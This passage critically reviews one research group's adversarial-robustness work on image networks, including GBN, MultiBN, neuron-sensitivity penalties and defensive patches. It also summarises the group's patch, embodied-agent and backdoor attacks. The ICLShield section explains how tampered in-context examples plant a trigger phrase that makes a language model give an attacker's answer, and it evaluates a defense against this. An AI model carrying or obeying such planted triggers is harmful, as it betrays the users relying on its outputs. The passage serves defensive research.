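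Training minimizes two losses. The first is the standard classification loss, computed on clean and attacked images with their correct labels. The second penalizes the gate for misidentifying the perturbation type. The training program generates the attacks itself, so the perturbation type of each batch is known, and the program sends the batch through the matching branch. Each branch therefore collects statistics from only one perturbation type.

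At inference the perturbation type is unknown, so GBN relies on the gate's estimate. *Removing Batch Normalization Boosts Adversarial Training* describes this as the basic difficulty with separate branches, since there is no oracle to identify whether a test image is clean or adversarial. GBN mixes the branches rather than choosing one, but the branches were trained on correctly sorted images, and the gate can be wrong at inference.

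### Accuracy and cost

In the 2020 version, GBN's union accuracy is far higher than that of earlier methods. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-20, a small image network, GBN scored 48.7%, compared with 37.9% for MSD. On MNIST, the scores were 68.9% and 38.9%. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes of 64 × 64 images, GBN scored 38.9% and the next best method 20.0%. The 2020 abstract gives the improvement as 10–20%, while the journal abstract refers only to "large margins".

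GBN does much worse on a perturbation type that it hasn't trained on. In the 2020 version of the paper, when Liu, Tang and colleagues left ℓ2 attacks out of training, accuracy under ℓ2 attack fell from 69.5% to 41.8%. Networks without branches don't seem to need ℓ2 training in the same way. Croce and Hein continued training their ℓ∞ network on only ℓ1 and ℓ∞ attacks, and it reached 68.1% accuracy under ℓ2 attack, as high as with methods that include ℓ2 in training.

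Croce and Hein explain this geometrically. If a linear classifier resists every permitted ℓ1 change and every permitted ℓ∞ change, it also resists any blend of the two, because the score for a blend lies between the scores for the two changes. With GBN's CIFAR-10 limits of 12 for ℓ1 and 0.03 for ℓ∞, by their formula the blends include every ℓ2 change up to 12/√400 = 0.6. The limit for ℓ2 attacks is only 0.5, so a linear classifier that resists the other two types would resist these as well. Deep networks are not linear, but Croce and Hein's result suggests that the argument roughly holds for them too.

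GBN may lose this benefit because its branches specialize. Without an ℓ2 branch, the gate has to divide ℓ2 examples among branches meant for other kinds of input. The two experiments are only loosely comparable because they used different networks and attacks, but those differences alone are unlikely to explain a drop of nearly 28 points. The drop also matters in practice because attackers can use perturbation types that the developer didn't anticipate.

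GBN is also slow. Training took 31.1 hours, compared with 7.7 for MSD, and inference took about three times as long as with an ordinary network. Croce and Hein's mixture of ℓ1 and ℓ∞ attacks added little training time, taking 160 seconds per epoch compared with 151 for ℓ∞ alone.

### MultiBN, a similar defense for video

Lo and Patel's *Defending Against Multiple and Unforeseen Adversarial Videos* (2020) proposed much the same design for video action recognition three months before the GBN paper. Their method, MultiBN, has three normalization branches: one for clean videos, one for ℓp attacks, and one for attacks that can be carried out physically, such as placing a sticker in the scene. GBN has a gate in each layer, whereas MultiBN has one separate detector that takes the whole video as input and sets the branch weights for every layer.

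Lo and Patel trained on PGD and adversarial rectangles, then added two unfamiliar attacks at test time, an adversarial border around each frame and changes to 100 pixels per frame. On UCF-101, a video dataset of 101 kinds of action, MultiBN's union accuracy was 34.8%, compared with 17.3% for AVG, 5.5% for MAX and 0.7% for MSD. MSD's low score is unsurprising because it was designed only for ℓp attacks.

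They also measured how much the detector's mistakes reduced accuracy. When they selected the correct branch by hand, union accuracy rose to 40.7% and clean accuracy rose from 74.2% to 83.7%. Most of the accuracy loss on clean videos therefore came from choosing the wrong branch rather than from adversarial training.

In another experiment, they made PGD examples using the gradients of one branch, then classified them with either the same branch or a different one. Accuracy on examples made with the clean branch was 21.3% when the clean branch classified them and 72.6% when the ℓp branch did. The ℓp branch had 46.4% accuracy on examples made with its own gradients. An attacker of GBN therefore does best to fool the clean branch while keeping the detector from switching to another one.

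Lo and Patel attacked the detector and the classifier together, and found this weaker than attacking the classification loss alone. But their combined attack rewarded any wrong choice of branch, while an attacker specifically wants the clean branch, so the test leaves that strategy largely unexplored.

### Signs of gradient masking in GBN

Liu, Tang and colleagues deny that GBN relies on gradient masking, but some of their results in the 2020 version match warning signs listed by Athalye and colleagues. On CIFAR-10, one-step FGSM lowered GBN's accuracy to 56.0%. The iterated attacks were less effective, probably because they got stuck. PGD with 1,000 steps lowered accuracy only to 58.1%, and ten steps of MI-FGSM, which repeats FGSM with momentum, lowered it only to 72.9%.

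The black-box results support the same conclusion. Square Attack, the random-search attack in AutoAttack, lowered accuracy more than APGD-CE, the version of PGD that uses the cross-entropy loss, on all three datasets. It also lowered accuracy more than every white-box attack in AutoAttack on MNIST and Tiny-ImageNet, and more than all but one, APGD with the other loss function, on CIFAR-10.

On Tiny-ImageNet, GBN's accuracy was 39.8% under AutoAttack and 39.4% under Square Attack alone. These figures are inconsistent because AutoAttack includes Square Attack, so accuracy under AutoAttack can't be the higher of the two. The difference is small and might come from separate runs of Square Attack, which is random.

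Liu, Tang and colleagues ran AutoAttack only for ℓ∞, so GBN's reported ℓ1 and ℓ2 accuracy depends on individual attacks of the kind that had trouble with ℓ∞. An ℓ2 version of AutoAttack already existed, and *Mind the box* (2021) added one for ℓ1 a few months later.

They did design an attack on the gates, which is the right idea for an adaptive test, but it left accuracy at 71–73%, higher than ordinary PGD did. An attacker can always ignore the gates and run PGD, so a good adaptive attack should do at least as well as PGD. Because this one was weaker, GBN's accuracy under it is little evidence that the defense is robust.

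Two other tests are more favorable to GBN. Liu, Tang and colleagues made adversarial examples through one branch chosen by hand, which avoids computing gradients through the gates, and GBN withstood them. The MultiBN experiments suggest that this test is limited, because the examples become much weaker if the gates then favor another branch. GBN also withstood several attacks that use no gradients. This is better evidence because gradient masking can't stop such attacks, though random search is inefficient on images with thousands of pixel values.

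These results do not prove that GBN fails. If the gates learned to recognize PGD examples, FGSM and Square Attack might outperform PGD simply because their noise is unfamiliar and the gates send the images to the wrong branch. In that case, the gradients would be usable and the weakness would lie in the gates. Under either explanation, PGD did not find GBN's worst case. Union accuracy already counts as errors the images that GBN misclassified only under FGSM, but 48.7% is still best read as an upper limit.

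### Robustness to several types since GBN

Later results on CIFAR-10 give some idea of how high that limit is. All the networks in this table faced ℓ1 attacks with a limit of 12:

| Method | Network | ℓ∞ limit | ℓ2 limit | Union accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GBN, 2020 version | ResNet-20 | 0.03 | 0.5 | 48.7% |
| MSD, as run by Croce and Hein | ResNet-18 | 8/255 (0.031) | 0.5 | 42.6% |
| RAMP | ResNet-18 | 8/255 | 0.5 | 44.6% |
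| RAMP + S2O | ResNet-18 | 2/255 (0.008) | 0.5 | 59.9% |
| RAMP + S2O | ResNet-18 | 8/255 | 1.5 | 37.5% |

In *RAMP*, Jiang and Singh (2024) observe that ℓ1 and ℓ∞ attacks conflict most. For images that a network classifies correctly under one of these attacks, their method trains the network to give similar predictions under the other. It also uses helpful parts of the weight updates from ordinary training to protect clean accuracy. The 44.6% score was measured under AutoAttack for all three perturbation types, at almost the same limits as GBN's.

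GBN's figure is about four points higher, with a smaller network and weaker tests. Separate branches may be that much better, but given the warning signs, the weaker tests seem at least as likely to explain the gap.

Progress under strong tests has been slow when the network stays the same. *S2O* (Jin, Yi and colleagues, 2026) added a penalty on correlations between weights to Jiang and Singh's method, and union accuracy at the larger ℓ2 limit rose from 37.1% to 37.5%. Tramèr and Boneh's 2019 training method scored 35.6% in the same comparison. Larger networks help more. Jiang and Singh reached 53.3% by further training networks already robust to one perturbation type, still well below the 75% that the best networks achieve against ℓ∞ attacks alone.

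Most published robustness scores cover only one type of perturbation and can be misleading about the others. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten models from RobustBench, a public ranking of robust networks, and found that accuracy was on average 23.5 points lower in the worst case over several types than under ℓ∞ attacks alone. Attacks with an ℓ1 limit consistently did the most damage to networks trained against ℓ∞ attacks.

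*Robust CurveMoE* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) also routes each image to a specialist, but it separates weights where GBN separates normalization statistics. A few layers of the network have four alternative sets of weights, for clean, ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ inputs, and a router in each of those layers picks one. Under AutoAttack, Robust CurveMoE's union accuracy was 18.2% on CIFAR-100 and 39.7% on ImageNet-100, each a little over two points above the best competing method tested.

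Zhang and Wang warn that an attacker could target the routers, using an ℓ∞ perturbation to steer an image to the ℓ1 specialist, which may have little resistance to it. To limit the damage from a wrong choice by the router, they accept a specialist only if its accuracy against the perturbation type it handles worst is within two points of the best available. This ensures that every specialist has some resistance to the other types.

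## The group's attacks and its other defenses

ANP and GBN protect against small changes spread across a whole image. Much of the group's attack research concerns other threats, such as stickers on products, objects that confuse X-ray scanners and tampered examples in a language model's prompt. The ANP and GBN papers cite the group's patch attacks as a reason to make networks robust, but their experiments test only norm-bounded noise and, for ANP, corruptions. Some of the group's other defenses address threats closer to those in its attack papers.

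### Attacks since 2019

An adversarial patch is a small area of an image, often a printed sticker, that the attacker can change without limit. The group's first patch attack in *Selected Publications*, from 2019, targeted autonomous driving. It used a generative network to make patches that look like scrawls.

In *Bias-based Universal Adversarial Patch Attack for Automatic Check-out*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2020) attacked systems that recognize a customer's goods by camera. To make a single patch that would work on almost any product, they used the textures of products that were hard for a network to classify, because image networks rely heavily on texture. The patch covered about 0.4% of the image and lowered accuracy to 5.4%, compared with 19.8% for the best earlier patch. Its effect on other networks varied, with accuracy at 22.2% on one and 73.7% on another. They also stuck printed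 patches on four real products and photographed them from various angles and distances. Accuracy fell from 100% to 56.3% on the shopping platform Taobao and from 95% to 55% on its competitor JD.

In *Spatiotemporal Attacks for Embodied Agents*, published the same year, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2020) attacked agents that move through an environment to carry out a task. The agents explored simulated houses to answer questions such as which room contains the chessboard. The attack changed the textures of furniture and other objects in the views that most influenced the agent's answer. When agents started ten steps from the target, accuracy fell from 50.2% to 6.2%. The altered textures still worked when the agent started somewhere else or was asked a different question about the same object.

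At the USENIX Security conference in 2023, the group presented an attack that uses physical objects to interfere with the detection of prohibited items in X-ray screening. Since then it has moved toward backdoors, which are hidden behaviors activated by a trigger, and jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to ignore its safety rules. dblp's *Aishan Liu* page lists papers on backdoor attacks against models that link images with text (2024), lane detection (2024), and robots controlled by language models (2025). Two jailbreak papers from 2025 describe attacks on models that accept both images and text, and on language models that control robots.

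### Stabilizing sensitive neurons

In September 2019, the month they posted ANP, several of the same researchers posted another defense that works on hidden layers. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks with Neuron Sensitivity*, measured how strongly each neuron reacts to an attack. By "neuron" they mean a whole channel of a layer. Its sensitivity is

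σ = average over images of ‖F(x) − F(x′)‖₁ / d,

where F(x) is the channel's output for a clean image, F(x′) is its output for the attacked version, and d is the number of values in the output. Suppose a channel produces (1, 2, 0, 1) for the clean image and (1, 4, 1, 0) for the attacked one. The differences add up to 4, and dividing by four values gives a sensitivity of 1. Zhang and colleagues treat the top 10% of neurons in each layer as the sensitive ones.

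They also divided each change by the size of the clean output to compare layers. In an ordinary VGG-16 under attack, this ratio grew from 1.18 in the tenth convolutional layer to 1.88 in the thirteenth, which fits ANP's premise that small changes grow as they pass through a network. After PGD adversarial training, the ratio in the thirteenth layer was 0.66.

Simply switching the sensitive neurons off would not work, because they also carry much of the information the network needs. When Zhang and colleagues scaled down the outputs of these neurons to about 70%, accuracy on clean images collapsed. Doing the same to an equal number of other neurons had little effect. Their method therefore keeps the neurons but penalizes them for reacting to an attack. It trains the network on

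adversarial training loss + λ · Σ ‖F(x) − F(x′)‖₁ / d,

where the sum covers the sensitive neurons in the chosen layers and λ, set to 5 for CIFAR-10, controls the strength of the penalty. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 in percent. NAttack is a black-box attack that searches by random sampling.

| Training | Clean | PGD | NAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training | 85.1 | 37.4 | 42.6 |
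| With penalty on random neurons | 83.5 | 35.5 | 43.3 |
| With penalty on all neurons | 85.2 | 37.9 | 43.4 |
| With penalty on sensitive neurons | 86.0 | 39.6 | 44.5 |

The choice of neurons seems to matter, since penalizing random ones reduced accuracy under PGD. Penalizing the sensitive neurons raised accuracy by 1.4 to 2.7 points under all six attacks tested, and raised clean accuracy slightly. On a 200-class subset of ImageNet, accuracy under PGD rose from 11.4% to 13.0%.

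These results don't show the usual signs of gradient masking, because PGD did more damage than FGSM and the black-box attacks did less than PGD. But PGD ran for at most ten steps, the same number as in training, and Zhang and colleagues did not design an attack against the penalty itself. A stronger test could easily erase a gain of about two points.

The experiments also complicate ANP's finding that shallow layers matter most. Both papers used VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, but the sensitivity penalty worked best on layers 8 to 13, with the earlier layers frozen during this stage of training. One possible explanation is that noise added to a shallow layer passes through all the deeper ones, so ANP's shallow noise may help partly by changing what the deeper layers learn.

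### Defensive Patches

A sticker can also make an object easier to recognize. In *Defensive Patches for Robust Recognition in the Physical World*, Wang, Yin and colleagues (2022) designed printed frames to go around objects such as traffic signs. The network needs no retraining, which is useful if the sign's owner has no control over the software in passing cars.

Each class has its own frame. Wang and colleagues first adjust the empty frame until a standard image network confidently assigns it to that class. They then place it around training images and adjust it for up to four networks. A second loss compares the correlations between pixels at different positions in the framed images, which is meant to preserve patterns that help all the networks.

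On CIFAR-10, with frames optimized for all four networks, VGG-16's accuracy rose from 54.7% to 91.0% on corrupted images and from 20.0% to 40.8% under an adversarial patch attack. Whoever chooses the frame must already know the correct class, which is reasonable for a road sign because the authority that puts it up knows what it means. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, however, every test image had the frame for its true class, which gave the network a strong hint about the answer. This probably explains why accuracy on undamaged images also rose, from 92.7% to 99.3%. The scores aren't directly comparable with those of defenses that have to work without knowing the label, because that task is much harder.

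A useful test would be to put the frame for one class around an object of a different class. If the network then predicted the frame's class, anyone with a printer could use these frames to attack it.

The frames often lower accuracy on networks they were not made for. Wang and colleagues made frames for each of the four networks and tested them on the other three, with clean images, corruptions, laser attacks and patch attacks. In 46 of these 48 comparisons, accuracy was lower with the frame than without it. Frames made for VGG-16 lowered ResNet-50's accuracy on clean images from 94.7% to 84.0%. Wang and colleagues describe transfer as a strength because their frames usually did better than an earlier type of helpful patch, but for a road sign the more relevant comparison is with no patch. They also report that frames made for several networks work better on unfamiliar ones.

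For the physical test, they photographed three traffic signs from nine positions in four conditions: normal, snowy, bright, and with an adversarial patch attached. The network recognized 51 of the 108 photos without a defense and 75 with the frames. Among the 27 photos with the patch, the number recognized rose from 8 to 17. The improvement appears for every sign, but each sign had only nine photos per condition, so a single photo changes the accuracy by 11 percentage points.

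### ICLShield

*ICLShield* protects language models rather than image networks. It defends in-context learning, in which developers put a few worked examples in a prompt to show a model what to do. If someone tampers with those examples, the model may behave normally until a certain phrase appears and then give the attacker's chosen answer. The attack doesn't change the model's weights, so defenses that clean the training data or repair the model don't help.

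Ren, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *ICLShield*, propose that the model learns two concepts from such a prompt: the real task and the attack. They derive the bound

probability that the attack succeeds ≤ 1 / (1 + R),

where R is how much more probable the task concept is than the attack concept, given the examples. Each example multiplies R by how much better it fits the task than the attack. If R is 1, the bound is 50%. If the defender adds six clean examples that each fit the task 1.5 times as well, R rises to about 11.4 and the bound falls to 8%.

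The theory depends on strong assumptions, including that each concept, on its own, would produce its intended answer with certainty. Another is that the probabilities of the two concepts are independent, although in this model they have to add up to 1. The bound is best read as a reason to try adding clean examples, not as a guarantee.

The defense adds clean examples from a trusted dataset without having to identify the bad ones. Half are those most similar to the examples already in the prompt, which may resemble the trigger. The other half are the ones the model answers correctly with the most confidence. Six examples gave a good balance between protection and prompt length.

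Across the main experiments, the defense lowered the attack's success rate by 29.1 points on average, while two older defenses that try to remove or disrupt the trigger lowered it by 3 to 4 points. On a small model, GPT-Neo 1.3B, it lowered the success rate in a sentiment task from 92.2% to 36.0%. Randomly chosen clean examples lowered the rate to about 45%, so most of the benefit came from adding clean examples, and selecting them carefully contributed the last nine points.

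Some of the results are much weaker:

- In a news classification task, clean accuracy across four models fell from 70.7% to 58.5% on average.
- On the largest model, OPT-66B, the attack still succeeded 76.4% of the time, and clean accuracy fell from 87.6% to 68.6%.
- On math problems with Llama 3 8B, the attacker's reasoning step still appeared in 64.3% of answers, down from 98.3%.

With GPT-4o, the attack's success rate in the sentiment task fell from 7.2% to 3.9%, but the attack rarely worked on that model even without the defense. An attacker who expects the defense could also add more bad examples. According to Ren and colleagues' formula, these would lower R again, so the number of clean examples a defender needs depends on how many bad ones the attacker adds.

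### Other defenses, up to January 2026

*Progressive Diversified Augmentation* (2021) uses more varied training data to improve robustness to several kinds of noise. *Balance Adversarial Training* (2023) addresses the problem that adversarial training can protect some classes much better than others. *Isolation and Induction* (2023) trains networks to resist model stealing, in which an attacker copies a model by querying it.

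The group's newer defenses mostly concern generative models and agents. In 2025 it posted papers on adversarial training against jailbreaks of multimodal language models, on T2VShield (a jailbreak defense for text-to-video models), and on SRD (a backdoor defense for vision-language models). *RoboSafe*, from December 2025, uses executable safety rules to stop embodied agents from taking dangerous actions. As of January 27, 2026, dblp listed only one paper from that year, *SafeBench*, which evaluates the safety of multimodal models rather than proposing a defense.

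### How the attacks and defenses are connected

The group's papers explain why it works on both attacks and defenses. In the embodied-agent paper, Liu and colleagues argue that attacks threaten security but also reveal a model's blind spots, which helps researchers build stronger models. Zhang and colleagues justify their work on neuron sensitivity in almost the same words. Liu also helped organize a 2022 workshop subtitled *Devil and Angel in Adversarial Machine Learning*, which suggests a similar view of the field.

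The embodied-agent paper also puts this argument into practice. Liu and colleagues trained one agent on their own adversarial textures and another on random noise, then attacked each of them directly. The test had 110 questions in five houses:

| Training | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy with random noise |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5.7% | 22.1% |
| With random noise | 8.5% | 32.9% |
| With adversarial textures | 23.6% | 38.9% |

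Adversarial training helped more than training with random noise did, even on scenes with random noise. The adversarially trained agent still got more than three quarters of the questions wrong under attack, so adversarial training is a partial defense at best. The checkout paper tests no defense, but it cites the work on neuron sensitivity as an example of how adversarial examples can help build robust models.

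The defense papers, in turn, cite the group's attacks but test on other people's:

| Defense | Related attacks by the group that it cites | Attacks in its main tests |
|---|---|---|
| ANP | Patches | Norm-bounded noise, corruptions |
| GBN | Patches | Norm-bounded noise |
| Neuron sensitivity | Patches, checkout, embodied agents | Norm-bounded noise |
| Defensive Patches | Patches, checkout | An older patch attack, lasers, corruptions |
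| ICLShield | Backdoors in embodied agents | Two outside backdoor attacks |

Wang and colleagues tested Defensive Patches against a patch attack from outside the group, published in 2017, which probably made the test easier than using the group's own attack would have. In the checkout experiments, the 2017 attack left 40.3% accuracy on product categories that weren't used to make the patch, compared with 7.2% for the group's attack. Defensive Patches might therefore give less protection against the group's patch, although the two papers used different images and networks. Still, well-known outside attacks make it easier to compare defenses, and a group that tests only on its own attacks might tune its defense to them.

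The clearest documented link between the group's attacks and its other defenses is a shared measure of how hard a network is to fool. In the checkout paper, Liu and colleagues counted the attack steps needed to change the class a network assigns to an image, and used a low count to show that their textures were a good starting point for an attack. Wang and colleagues cite this method and use it to test a defense, finding that the attack needed more steps when a defensive frame was in place.

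The two kinds of patch have other techniques in common. Both papers use the same equation to paste a patch onto an image:

x′ = (1 − M) ⊙ x + M ⊙ δ.

Here δ is the patch, M marks where it goes, and ⊙ multiplies the images pixel by pixel. The attacker chooses δ to make the correct class less likely, while the defender chooses it to make that class more likely. The attack starts from textures that leave a network uncertain, and the defense starts from patterns that make it confident. Both use a measure of correlations from work on image style. The group's experience with attacks probably helped it design the defense, but the techniques they share are common, and Wang and colleagues don't credit the attack for them.

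Attention maps, which estimate how much each part of the input influences a network's answer, are also used in both attacks and defenses. The embodied-agent attack uses them to choose which views to target, and Wang and colleagues use them to show that their frames make a network use more of the image. *One Neuron to Fool Them All* (2020), which is not by Liu's group, also uses neuron sensitivity, which it defines as the smallest change to one neuron's output that causes a mistake, both to construct attacks and to assess robustness.

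Attack and defensive patches both work because networks rely heavily on small, local patterns. At the end of the checkout paper, Liu and colleagues ask whether removing texture from the training data would make networks more robust. Defensive Patches instead uses the networks' reliance on local patterns to help them. If a future network relied less on such patterns, attack patches would probably fool it less often, but defensive patches might also help it less.
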